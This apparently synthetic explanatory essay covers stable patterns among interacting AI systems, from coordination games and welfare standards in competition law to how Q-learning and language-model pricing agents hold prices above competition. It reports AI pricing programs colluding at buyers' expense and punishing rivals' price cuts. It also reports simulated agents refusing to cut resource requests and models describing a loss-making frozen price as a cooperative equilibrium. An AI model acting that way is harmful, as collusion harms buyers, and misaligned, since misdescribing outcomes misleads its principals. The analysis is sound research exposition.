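# Judging whether stable behaviour among interacting AI systems is desirable or entrenched dysfunction

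## Why a stable pattern can be a bad one

When several AI systems act in the same environment, each adjusts to what the others do, and their joint behaviour often settles into a pattern. Competing shops let software set their prices, and after some months the programs settle on a price that none of them cuts. Advertisers use programs that bid repeatedly in the same auctions, and their bids settle at levels that hardly change. A ranking system promotes posts that draw attention, the people who write posts learn what it promotes, and the two soon adapt to each other.

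All three look calm from outside. A calm pattern can be healthy, as when traffic keeps to one side of the road, but harm can also build up while nothing visibly changes. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) contrasts a sudden blackout in an AI-run power grid, which everyone would notice, with slow erosion. Its example of erosion is the growing polarisation that comes from media, ranking algorithms and public opinion acting on one another.

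### What "stable" can mean

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an equilibrium is a combination of behaviours in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour alone. This definition does not compare the combination with others the participants could have had instead.

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An equilibrium can last for years even when an obvious Pareto improvement exists, because the improvement may need several participants to change their behaviour at the same time.

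When people call a pattern stable, they may mean that it is an equilibrium. They may also mean that it gradually returns after a disturbance, such as a few programs making errors or being switched off for a day. Or they may mean that new systems adopt it, so it outlasts the ones that started it.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no learning process meeting a short list of minimal conditions is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game. So learning programs in a market may not reach an equilibrium that exists in theory, even if the market looks settled.

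A convention that works well among its followers can fail when a newcomer arrives who cannot switch to it. People pick up norms quickly when they change groups, for instance from student to faculty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) treats this as evidence that people don't need a long upbringing in a norm to follow it. Software may be less adaptable. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to pull right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull left, as in India. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The model is too old to reliably indicate how often current systems would fail, but this kind of failure does not depend on the model.

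### One game, two conventions

In a simple example, agents from a large population meet in random pairs, and each chooses A or B. These could be two message formats, with A the richer one. If both agents choose A, each gets 2 points; if both choose B, each gets 1; if their choices differ, neither gets any.

Suppose everyone plays B. An agent that switches to A alone meets only B-players, and its payoff drops from 1 to 0, so all-B is an equilibrium. All-A is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to B alone drops from 2 to 0. Moving the whole population from B to A would be a Pareto improvement that doubles every agent's payoff, but no agent has a reason to switch first.

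How many would have to move together? Let *x* be the share playing A. An A-player meets another A-player with probability *x* and so earns 2*x* on average, while a B-player earns 1 − *x*. A pays better when

2*x* > 1 − *x*, that is, when *x* > 1/3.

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, derive a general threshold for choosing A over B. If matching a neighbour on A yields *a* and matching on B yields *b*, A is the better choice when at least a fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) of an agent's neighbours use it.

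If less than a third of the population switches from B to A, the agents that switched do better by going back, and the population returns to B. If more than a third switches, the rest follow. Once A is established, more than two thirds must leave it before the others follow, so dislodging it takes twice as many agents. A pattern is entrenched when it returns after small disturbances and no participant can end it alone, so both conventions are entrenched.

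The remaining equilibrium, at exactly one third A-players, is unstable. Every agent there earns 2/3 whichever way it plays, so none gains by switching, but a slight change in the share of A-players in either direction sends the whole population to A or to B.

The first agents to switch to A earn less than they did before. Everyone earned 1 under B, and an A-player earns 2*x*, so the early switchers are worse off until more than half the population has joined them. This holds even between one third and one half, where switching is already the best move for every agent still on B. Getting past the threshold therefore takes agents that will bear a temporary loss, or someone who controls many agents at once, such as a developer who updates a third of them overnight. Committed minorities have overturned conventions among language-model agents (large language models that act repeatedly towards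 a given goal), and Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the share needed depends on which two conventions compete.

Who deals with whom also matters. When agents deal mostly with a few neighbours, the threshold applies to each agent's neighbours, not to the whole population. Easley and Kleinberg give the example of a seventeen-member network where the payoff is 3 for A and 2 for the alternative, so the threshold is two fifths. Two initial adopters of A bring over five more, and then the spread stops at the edge of a tightly knit group. If the payoff for A rises from 3 to 4, everyone switches.

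Agents occasionally err or experiment, and if enough of them do so at once, the population can eventually leave a bad pattern. A pattern is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the error rate shrinks towards zero. The results in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) imply that A is stochastically stable in the present game whatever the agents' attitude to risk. But about a third of the agents must err before the others' corrections undo the errors, and in a large population the wait can be enormous.

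Populations do not always settle on the better pattern in the long run either. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies populations whose members differ in their attitude to risk. In its example, two A-players get 4 each and two B-players get 2 each, but when an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player gets nothing and the B-player gets 3. 30% of the agents seek risk and play A, and the rest avoid risk and play B. The average payoff is 1.97, slightly below the 2 they would get if everyone played B and far below the 4 they would get if everyone played A. Every agent would be better off if everyone played A, even after adjusting for its own attitude to risk, but none has a reason to switch alone. For some combinations of risk attitudes and group sizes, such a split is the only stochastically stable state.

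### The bystander

So far, the game has included only the agents' own payoffs. Now suppose a bystander loses 5 in every encounter where either agent plays A.

| Encounter | Each agent | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| Both play B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One of each | 0 | −5 | −5 |

For the two agents alone, convention A has a higher total payoff than B (4 versus 2). Including the bystander lowers A's total to −1 and leaves B's at 2, so switching from B to A moves the agents into a bad convention instead of out of one.

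Nothing the agents respond to has changed. A population playing B still switches to A once more than a third of its agents have, while a population playing A switches to B only once more than two thirds have. Occasional errors still favour A in the long run, and a newcomer to an all-A population still does best by playing A. Every stability test therefore gives the same result as before, even though A now does more harm than good.

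Markets offer a familiar example of cooperation that harms bystanders. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as, in general, secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. In the classic case, sellers successfully cooperate to keep prices above the competitive level, and buyers pay the higher prices.

Once the bystander is included, the Pareto test can no longer rank the two conventions. Moving from B to A leaves the bystander 5 worse off, and moving from A to B leaves each agent 1 worse off, so neither move is a Pareto improvement. Ranking them requires deciding how much the bystander's loss counts. If it has weight *w*, against 1 for each agent, A totals 4 − 5*w* and B totals 2, so A ranks higher whenever *w* is below two fifths. Someone who gives the bystander's loss a weight of one third will therefore favour A without making any arithmetical mistake.

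A standpoint is the set of people whose gains and losses an assessor counts, and the weight each receives. A dysfunction is a consequence of a pattern that harms a named person, group or system, though the same pattern may well benefit another. With AI systems, the assessor must first decide whose gains the agents' column in the table represents. The 2s and 1s usually stand for the gains of a principal, the person or firm an agent acts for, rather than anything that happens to the software.

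In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) observe that agents can each perform competently for their own objectives and still produce collective results that are inefficient, biased or unstable. Darius and colleagues advise judging such effects at the level of the whole system, by the system's goal. That is sound advice when the system has a single goal, but a market does not, because sellers and buyers want different prices. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they call the idea that one can always identify the "right" equilibrium contentious.

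Judging a stable pattern also requires an alternative to compare it with. In *Evaluating Bad Norms* (2018), the philosopher John Thrasher concludes that it is more accurate to call norms "better" or "worse" than "good" or "bad". In the game, B is a poor convention compared with A if only the agents count, but a decent one if the bystander counts too.

### Whose losses count, and what holds the pattern

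The example raises two questions about any settled pattern: whose gains and losses count, and what keeps the pattern in place. In arguments about AI systems, it is easy to mistake an answer to either question for an answer to the other.

Suppose first that everybody comes to agree that A is the worse convention. The bystander could bring this about by paying two agents 1.5 each whenever both play B. Each agent then gets 2.5, more than the 2 it gets when both play A, and the bystander pays 3 instead of losing 5. Everyone is better off under all-B with the payment than under all-A, so the judgement no longer depends on whose standpoint is taken. But a population playing A stays there, because an agent that switches to B alone still gets nothing. With the payment, more than four ninths of the agents must switch together before the rest follow, compared with more than two thirds without it.

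Agreeing that a pattern is harmful also doesn't establish why it persists. In the A/B game, a one-off agreement to move together would fix the problem for good, because the agents would stay where they had moved. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, construct a case where they would not stay. Two firms each choose an AI model to bargain over a contract, either strong and costly or weak and cheap, and the second firm can also add a market-price tool. In the only equilibrium, both choose the cheap model, the second firm adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. Both would earn more if they used strong models without the tool, with 3.91 for the first firm and 4.23 for the second. But from there, the first firm could earn 4.84 by switching back to the cheap model on its own, and the second could earn 5.04 by switching back on its own and adding the tool. An agreement to use strong models would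 therefore fail unless someone enforced it.

This kind of problem occurs among language-model agents in simulation. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some agents sharing a resource refused to lower their requests and left others to cut back. Giving them more information often didn't solve the problem, and rewriting their instructions reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

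Knowing what keeps a pattern stable, even the exact fraction of participants who must switch to end it, doesn't tell us whether the pattern is desirable. Drivers keep to the right because other drivers do, and agents play A because other agents do. The mechanism is the same, but only the agents' pattern makes a bystander lose 5. Harm doesn't by itself make a pattern less stable, either. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, gives the example of corruption, which can persist even when the damage it does brings a society to the brink of collapse.

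Two bodies of theory bear on these questions. Mechanism design chooses the rules of an interaction so that self-interested behaviour produces a wanted outcome. For example, charging each agent 2.5 for each play of A, half the bystander's loss, would make A a losing choice even when the others all play A. Someone must still decide which outcome is wanted. When Madmon and Tennenholtz forbid the market-price tool in their bargaining example, the firms' combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Functional explanation, from sociology, accounts for a practice by its benefits to a group or society. Its critics reply that many norms persist even though they are harmful or inefficient.

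## Who gains and who loses from the same stable price

A stable price set by programs is easier to score than most stable patterns because sellers' gains and buyers' losses can both be measured in money. Several recent experiments use the same simulated market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran it mainly with two sellers to test whether learning programs would learn to collude. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used four sellers so that language models from four companies could compete.

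### A market with four sellers

Each seller offers one product. The four products are equally good but not identical, like four brands of coffee. In every round the sellers post their prices at the same moment, and each buyer takes one product or buys nothing. The share of buyers who choose seller *i* is

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / (Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)).

Here a = 2 is the quality of every product, a₀ = 0 is the value of buying nothing, and μ = 0.25 reflects how much buyers' tastes differ between brands. If μ were close to zero, the slightest price cut would win almost every buyer. Each unit costs its seller 1 to supply, so a seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

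If only one round mattered, each seller would choose its most profitable price given the other three sellers' prices. With this demand formula, that price exceeds cost by μ/(1 − qᵢ). When all four sellers price this way, each serves 24.6% of buyers and adds 0.25/0.754, or about 0.331, to its cost. The resulting price of 1.331 is the competitive benchmark, and each seller earns 0.0815 a round.

Now suppose one owner sets all four prices. A buyer who switches brands still buys from this owner, who loses a sale only when a buyer gives up coffee. The best markup is then μ divided by the share of buyers who buy nothing. That gives the monopoly price of 2.054, at which each product earns 0.2011.

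The collusion index places an observed profit on the scale between these two. If π is the average profit per seller, the index is

Δ = (π − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815),

which is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at joint monopoly. Calvano and colleagues call the same measure the average profit gain.

A seller acting alone could gain by cutting its price from 2.054 to 1.50. It would earn 0.34 in that round, while each rival's profit would fall to about 0.08. Calvano and colleagues nevertheless found that simple learning programs come to hold prices well above the benchmark. The demand formula is enough to work out how such a price affects buyers and sellers, whatever keeps it in place.

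### From 1.331 to 2.054

Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid. In this market it equals 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the demand formula's denominator, which is the sum of the four sellers' exponential terms plus 1 for buying nothing. The table shows the results at three prices, with each figure rounded separately.

| | Competitive benchmark | Joint monopoly | All four at 3.00 |
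|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.331 | 2.054 | 3.000 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% | 93.2% |
| Consumer surplus | 1.019 | 0.360 | 0.018 |
| Profit of all four sellers | 0.326 | 0.804 | 0.137 |
| Total surplus | 1.345 | 1.164 | 0.154 |
| Collusion index | 0 | 1 | −0.40 |

When the price rises from 1.331 to 2.054, buyers lose 0.660 and sellers gain 0.479. Most of the buyers' loss, 0.552, comes from the 76% who still buy and pay 0.723 more each. Another 22% stop buying and lose 0.108 in total. Sellers forgo the 0.073 of profit they would have made from these buyers at the old price. These two losses add up to 0.181, the difference between what buyers lose and what sellers gain. Economists call this the deadweight loss, the value that disappears because trades no longer happen.

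The last column is there because some of Lee's markets froze at exactly 3.00. Buyers and sellers are both worse off at that price than under competition, so the pattern is bad by any standard that gives weight to either group. Yet the collusion index is negative, as it would be if the sellers were undercutting one another below the benchmark. The index measures profit, which sellers can lose by driving customers away as well as by competing for them.

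When the price rises to 2.054, buyers lose 0.660 in consumer surplus and firms gain 0.479 in profit, so total surplus falls. An assessor who counts only buyers, or who counts everybody's money equally, will therefore judge the higher price worse. If a unit of buyers' money has weight *w* and a unit of profit has weight 1, the rise changes the weighted total by 0.479 − 0.660*w*, which is positive when *w* is below about 0.73. The firms' owners can be expected to give buyers' money a weight that low, and so might a government whose firms sell mostly abroad.

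This threshold stays below 1 as long as the higher price brings no other benefit, because sellers gain only part of what buyers lose. If the programs also save the four firms 0.25 a round in staff costs, total surplus is higher at a price of 2.054 than at 1.331, consumer surplus is as low as before, and the threshold rises to about 1.1. Whether the higher price is better then depends largely on whether profit counts.

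### A case decided by the weight

Canada's competition authorities faced this problem when Superior Propane merged with a rival, ICG Propane. By the competition commissioner's estimate, the merger would move $40.5 million a year from buyers to the firm and cause a deadweight loss of $3 million. It would also save about $29 million in costs. Sanderson (2002), in *Competition Tribunal's Redetermination Decision in Superior Propane*, sets out the calculation, which gives profit a weight of 1 and solves for the buyers' weight at which gains and losses cancel:

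(transfer + cost savings) − *w* × (transfer + deadweight loss) = 0.

The merger did more harm than good only if we weight a buyer's dollar at more than about 1.6 times a shareholder's (69.5/43.5).

The advantage of this method is that people need to agree only on whether the weight is above or below 1.6, but even that proved hard. The Competition Tribunal's *The Commissioner of Competition v. Superior Propane Inc* (2002) records that bottled propane took 1.68% of spending in the poorest fifth of households and 0.07% in the richest fifth. But 29.1% of the richest households bought some, against 4.7% of the poorest, and some buyers used it for barbecues or swimming pools. About nine tenths of the merged firm's sales would go to businesses, whose owners might be richer or poorer than the firm's shareholders.

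The Tribunal decided that poor households with no good alternative to propane deserved more weight than shareholders, though it could not tell how much more. It gave the other buyers the same weight as shareholders. On the evidence it had, the harmful part of the $40.5 million transfer, which came from the poorest households, was about $2.6 million, and the majority let the merger stand.

Canada has since repealed the defence that allowed this trade-off. Rook and Schwartz (2026), in *Competition Bureau Draft Guidelines*, quote the Bureau's new position that when a merger raises significant competition concerns, even rigorously supported efficiency gains are "unlikely to change our conclusions". They object that the Bureau would hold evidence of efficiency to a higher standard than evidence of market share.

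### Whether profit should count in full

Economists who want to count profit in full can accept that shareholders are, on average, richer than customers. Their best argument is that taxes can help poorer people at a lower cost than competition law can. Kaplow (2011), in *On the Choice of Welfare Standards in Competition Law*, compares two legal rules. The first leaves consumers and producers with 10 each, and the second leaves consumers with 12 and producers with 2. If the government chose the first rule, taxed producers 5 and gave the money to consumers, consumers would have 15 and producers 5, so both would be better off than under the second rule.

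Taxing the rich to help the poor weakens the incentive to work. Kaplow argues that this is no reason to use competition law instead, because competition law weakens the incentive just as much if it moves the same income from the same people, and it also wastes some surplus.

The objection that the tax may never come is harder to answer. Kaplow suggests that governments adjust taxes over the long run to the distribution of income, and so would undo any redistribution that competition law achieved. Kaplow more or less says that this is a guess about politics, and it does little for a buyer who is overpaying this year.

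Another practical argument for equal weights is that it is difficult to judge who deserves a dollar more, as Sanderson points out and the propane case shows. Heyer (2006), in *Welfare Standards and Merger Analysis*, is unpersuaded by three objections to total surplus: that it conflicts with the law, costs more to apply and ignores distribution.

On the other side, Pittman (2007), in *Consumer Surplus as the Appropriate Standard for Antitrust Enforcement*, stresses that mergers can transfer far more from buyers to sellers than they destroy or save, and that total surplus leaves this transfer out. The same is true of the four-seller market, where the sellers' gain of 0.479 is more than two and a half times the deadweight loss. An assessor who treats the transfer as neutral ignores the largest effect of the price. Zerbe and Knott (2004), in *An Economic Justification for a Price Standard in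 Merger Policy*, add that people are willing to pay for equity as well as efficiency, so there is an economic reason to give consumers more weight.

Concern for people with low and middle incomes supports giving sellers' profits less weight than buyers' losses, but not zero weight. Kaplow considers a merger that costs consumers 1 and brings producers 10. Some of the 10 reaches pension savers and employees, and much of the 1 falls on people with above-average incomes, so people with low and middle incomes may gain overall.

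The choice of measure also affects which price rises matter most. If all four sellers raise their prices by 0.01 from the competitive benchmark, buyers lose 0.0098 and total surplus falls by 0.0002. If they raise them by 0.01 from the monopoly price, buyers lose 0.0076 and total surplus falls by the same amount, because profit no longer rises with price. An authority that protects buyers should worry most about markets that were competitive until recently, while one that protects total surplus should worry most about markets where prices are already high. Kaplow notes that most merger regimes are stricter in markets that are already uncompetitive, which fits a total surplus standard, although most of these regimes claim to serve consumers.

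In a calculation Sanderson reports for the propane case, accounting for the market power the firms had before they merged raises the deadweight loss from $3 million to $25.5 million and lowers the critical weight from 1.6 to 1.1.

### Compensation that nobody pays

The usual justification for counting everyone's money equally comes from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes their test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. A return from 2.054 to 1.331 passes because buyers gain 0.660 and could pay sellers the 0.479 they lose, keeping 0.181. The rise from 1.331 to 2.054 fails, so the test can rank the two prices, which the Pareto test cannot do.

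But the winners only have to be able to compensate the losers, not actually do it, so a change can pass the test even if one person gains and everyone else loses. Some defenders reply that over many decisions people will win about as often as they lose. *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard* (Glick, Lozada and Bush, 2026) argues that they won't, because adding up willingness to pay gives richer people, who can pay more, greater influence on every decision, and the poor fall further behind each time. Under the refined measures that Hicks proposed, a policy can pass the test and then, once a government has adopted it, reversing it can pass too.

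The four-seller market doesn't model buyers' incomes, so the 22% who stop buying at the monopoly price count for 0.108 whether they don't much like coffee or can't afford it.

### Protecting competition instead

In the United States, the dispute extends to whether courts should judge by surplus at all. The dominant approach among antitrust practitioners is the consumer welfare standard, which Robert Bork, a judge and legal scholar, promoted in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). The name has caused confusion from the start, and two lawyers who both endorse the standard can disagree about whether the sellers' 0.479 counts. Kaplow blames Bork's usage for the habit of including producers' profit in "consumer welfare", while Glick and colleagues report a consensus that Bork meant consumer surplus.

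The rival approach is to protect the competitive process. A court examines whether a firm's conduct weakens rivalry and presumes that rivalry will bring what Congress wanted, including lower prices, protection for small firms and less concentrated private power. If a firm has excluded rivals in a way that reduces competition, that is enough for the court to rule against it. Under the consumer welfare standard, the firm could still defend itself by proving that output rose and prices fell.

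Jonathan Kanter, as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law should protect competition because Congress chose that goal, whereas the phrase "consumer welfare standard" appears in no statute. The Supreme Court has quoted Bork's description of the main antitrust statute as a "consumer welfare prescription", but Glick and colleagues conclude that the Court has not clearly endorsed either approach. They also think the theory behind consumer surplus is too weak to replace the goals Congress set.

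In *Wither Consumer Welfare?*, Ginsburg (2025) defends the consumer welfare standard, crediting it with more than four decades of predictable decisions. The standard can also deal with cases where rivalry doesn't help buyers. Even Glick and colleagues acknowledge that new entrants can make consumers worse off where large-scale production is much cheaper. Truth on the Market's *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again* (2026) adds that competition with China has strengthened the case for a standard centred on efficiency and innovation. Moss (2026), in *Charting a Center-Left Course For Antitrust Enforcement*, takes a middle position and would keep the standard but read it broadly enough to cover more than price.

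Farrell and Katz (2006) think the debate over whether to use consumer or total surplus overlooks that antitrust law protects competition rather than maximising either one. The law therefore allows many actions that lower welfare. For example, a monopolist can legally charge a high price in the United States, because courts require exclusionary conduct as well as monopoly power to find a violation.

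A stable price among programs is easier to judge by surplus than by harm to the competitive process. The losses at 2.054 follow from the demand formula, regardless of how the sellers reached that price. A court that protects the competitive process would find all four sellers still in business and nobody excluded, so it would have to look at how the programs respond to one another. Glick and colleagues count practices that reduce rivals' incentives to compete as harm to the process, so a program that reliably punishes price cuts might cause such harm. The court would need evidence of that conduct, which the price alone doesn't provide.

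### People the surplus figures miss

The table has rows for buyers and sellers, but many prices also affect other people. Glick and colleagues point out that economic surplus also includes workers' gains, the difference between their pay and the least they would have accepted. Pricing software can change that difference directly. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes an Oxford study of 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation and before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. If they are right, an assessor who compared only the passengers' loss with the company's gain would have missed the drivers' loss.

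The effects also spread to other markets. A restaurant that pays more for propane may pass the cost on to its guests, without their knowing, by raising menu prices. A farmer who dries grain with propane may have to absorb the cost. The Competition Tribunal thought it was important how this burden was shared, but had no evidence to work it out.

It is even harder to tell whether later entrants gain or lose. If a fifth seller with the same quality and cost posts 1.50 while the other four stay at 2.054, it earns 0.32 in that round, so the high price seems to encourage entry. But if all five then settle at the competitive price for five sellers, each earns only about 0.06, and the entrant may never recover what it spent to enter. The result depends on how the four programs react to the entrant, which the table doesn't show.

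Even the buyers' row can be misleading, because consumer surplus is based on the assumption that a purchase shows the buyer is better off for having the choice. That assumption fails for products that people use only because others do.

### Whose payoff the agent's is

A price can be good for the four sellers as a group but bad for a particular agent's principal, which usually cares about its own profit. If one rival drops to 1.50, a seller whose program stays at 2.054 earns 0.0785, slightly less than it would under competition. In several of Lee's mixed markets, the firm whose model did most to keep prices up earned less than rivals that priced just below it.

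The firm keeps the profit, though the program has a payoff of its own in one sense. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms adjust their behaviour to a reward set equal to profit, and Lee prompts each language model to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Kaplow defines welfare as the well-being of individuals, and Glick and colleagues define it as the well-being of humans. On either definition, the program's reward matters only as a record of what somebody else gains.

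Counting the four programs' rewards separately would be a serious mistake, because total surplus already includes them as profits. An assessor who adds them again gets a total of 1.671 at the competitive benchmark and 1.969 at the monopoly price, so the monopoly price looks better only because of the double counting.

In August 2026 an American appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, similarly attributed an AI agent's conduct to its user. It set aside an order Amazon had obtained blocking a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity, reasoning that since the agent acts only on its user's instructions, "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The underlying case continues.

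An agent's own account of how well it is doing is no substitute for the principal's profit either. Lee reports that in the markets that froze at 3.00, the models described the price as a stable cooperative equilibrium, while each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. If an AI system had well-being of its own, Kaplow's definition might include it, though Glick and colleagues' would not. An assessor would then need to know how that well-being changes with the price, and the firm's profit is not evidence of that.

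## How learning algorithms keep prices high

When all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.054, any one of them can earn more for a round by undercutting the others, so something must keep them from doing so. The most profitable cut, to about 1.60, raises that seller's profit for the round from 0.201 to 0.355.

A seller might not take this gain because it expects the others to cut their prices in reply, or because its program never found it. Economists have argued for several years about which explains the high prices that learning programs reach in simulations. The answer determines whether the price is entrenched or would end as soon as one seller's program searched more thoroughly.

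### How a threat can hold a price

Suppose every seller follows the same rule: charge 2.054 as long as everyone else has, and if anyone ever charges less, charge the competitive price of 1.331 from then on. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to profit one round from now, compared with profit today. A seller that keeps to 2.054 earns 0.201 in every round, which is worth 0.201/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cuts earns 0.355 once and 0.0815 in every later round. Keeping the price high is at least as good when

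0.201/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.355 + 0.0815δ/(1 − δ),

that is, when δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56.

Firms that change prices daily or hourly will easily meet this condition, since few of them value tomorrow's profit at only 56% of today's. With two sellers the threshold falls to about 0.40, because a seller that cuts its price has only one rival to take customers from. The threat is also credible because everyone charging 1.331 is itself an equilibrium, so no seller has to act against its own interest to carry it out.

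The punishment need not last forever. If δ is 0.95, a seller that cuts its price gains 0.154 but then loses about 0.22 over two rounds at 1.331. Sellers could therefore deter cuts with a short price war followed by a return to 2.054. The high price would survive an occasional error, whereas under the grim trigger a single error ends it permanently.

So patience isn't much of an obstacle. It is less obvious how programs that nobody told about punishment would come to use it.

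### What a Q-learning program does

Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method that dates from 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning a situation it can tell apart from others, and a column for each action. In pricing experiments, the state is usually the list of prices that all sellers charged in the last round, and the action is the price to charge now. Each entry estimates the total profit the program will earn if it charges that price in that state and chooses well afterwards, with profit from later rounds discounted by δ.

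Every round goes the same way:

1. The program finds the row for the last round's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row. With some probability it explores instead, which means that it charges a price picked at random.
3. It observes its profit and the new prices, which determine the next row.
4. It updates the entry for the price it just charged and leaves all the others alone.

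The update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new experience:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old. In an example with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, two sellers charge the monopoly price and each earns 0.34 a round. One program then explores a price cut whose entry is 6.50. The cut earns it 0.41, but the highest entry in the row for the next state, in which the rival has just seen the cut, is only 6.00. The entry for the cut becomes 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 6.44. It falls even though the cut raised profit in that round, because the cut led to a state with a lower estimated value. A rival's habit of answering cuts can therefore lower the estimated value of cutting, although the program has no model of the rival.

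A single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best strategy if it explores enough. This is not guaranteed when several programs learn at the same time, because each program's environment changes as the others learn.

### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues put two of these programs into a version of the market with two sellers instead of four, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 states. The programs chose entirely at random at first, then did so less often over time. In the main setting, a program still chose at random in about 67% of rounds after 100,000 rounds and in about 2% after a million.

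Each session ran until neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds, which typically took from 400,000 to several million rounds. If each round lasted a few minutes, this would take years, so a firm would have to do much of the training in a simulation before using the program.

Over 1,000 sessions in the main setting, the collusion index averaged 0.85. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. The four-seller figure corresponds to every seller charging about 1.63, which leaves buyers about 0.29 a round worse off than under competition.

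High prices alone don't show what keeps them high, so Calvano and colleagues also ran an experiment on programs that had settled. They forced one program to make the most profitable price cut for a single round, then let both continue. The other program cut its price in the next round, for example by about 13%, from 1.78 to 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut lost money once later rounds were counted, and on average it reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4%.

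The researchers also tested conditions that made punishment pointless or impossible. When they lowered δ to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16, and part of that comes from the gaps between the 15 available prices. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that no program could react to a cut, the index was also close to what the gaps alone would produce. The programs learned to compete when competing was the only equilibrium, which is a good argument that rivals' reactions contributed to the high prices.

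Some of the price paths also support this reading. After a small forced price cut, both programs dropped their prices below the cut price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would cause this further drop, while a simple return to the system's resting point would not.

### High prices without any threat

Programs can also reach high prices when no threat could sustain those prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, studied programs that give future profit no weight, so a later price war cannot deter them from cutting prices. They found that programs that learn only about the price they charged (asynchronous learning) can end up close to the monopoly price, while programs that also work out what every other price would have earned (synchronous learning) end up at the competitive price.

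Learning about one price at a time can leave a program with outdated estimates. Suppose two sellers offer identical products and all buyers go to the cheaper one. Early on, a program tries 1.50 while its rival charges 1.10. It sells nothing, so the entry for 1.50 drops. Later the rival moves up to 1.60. A price of 1.50 would now win the whole market, but its entry is still low. The program can correct the entry only by trying 1.50 again, which it won't do if it has stopped exploring.

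Programs can also become coordinated with one another. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed two memoryless programs that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each would always earn more in a given round by defecting, but the two programs' estimates of each action's value become statistically linked, which the paper calls spontaneous coupling, and from time to time both cooperate. This happens because each program updates one estimate at a time and updates the estimate for defecting more often. A program's estimates for the two actions can then stay nearly equal while it moves back and forth between them.

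Simpler algorithms than Q-learning can also keep prices high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines sellers that fit a simple demand model to past data and charge the best price according to that model. If rivals' prices rise when a seller raises its own, the seller loses few customers, and a model that leaves out rivals underestimates how sensitive buyers are to price. The seller then charges too much. No seller punishes another, but their prices come to move together even when they experiment independently.

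### Genuine or spurious

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered that such cases are real but differ from their own. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) and *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they call collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation, and spurious if the sellers are missing a chance to earn more.

They traced the difference to how the programs explore. The programs of Asker and colleagues started with table entries that were all far too high, a method computer scientists call optimistic initialisation. Such a program charges the price with the highest entry, earns less than the entry predicted, lowers that entry and moves on to another price, until the entries match what it earns. The 2020 programs started from neutral entries and explored at random.

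The 2023 paper compares the two methods in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Without memory, programs that explored at random nearly always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while programs with optimistic entries settled well above it. With a memory of one round, programs that explored at random stayed competitive when δ was low and earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when δ was high. Programs with optimistic entries charged high prices even when δ was close to zero.

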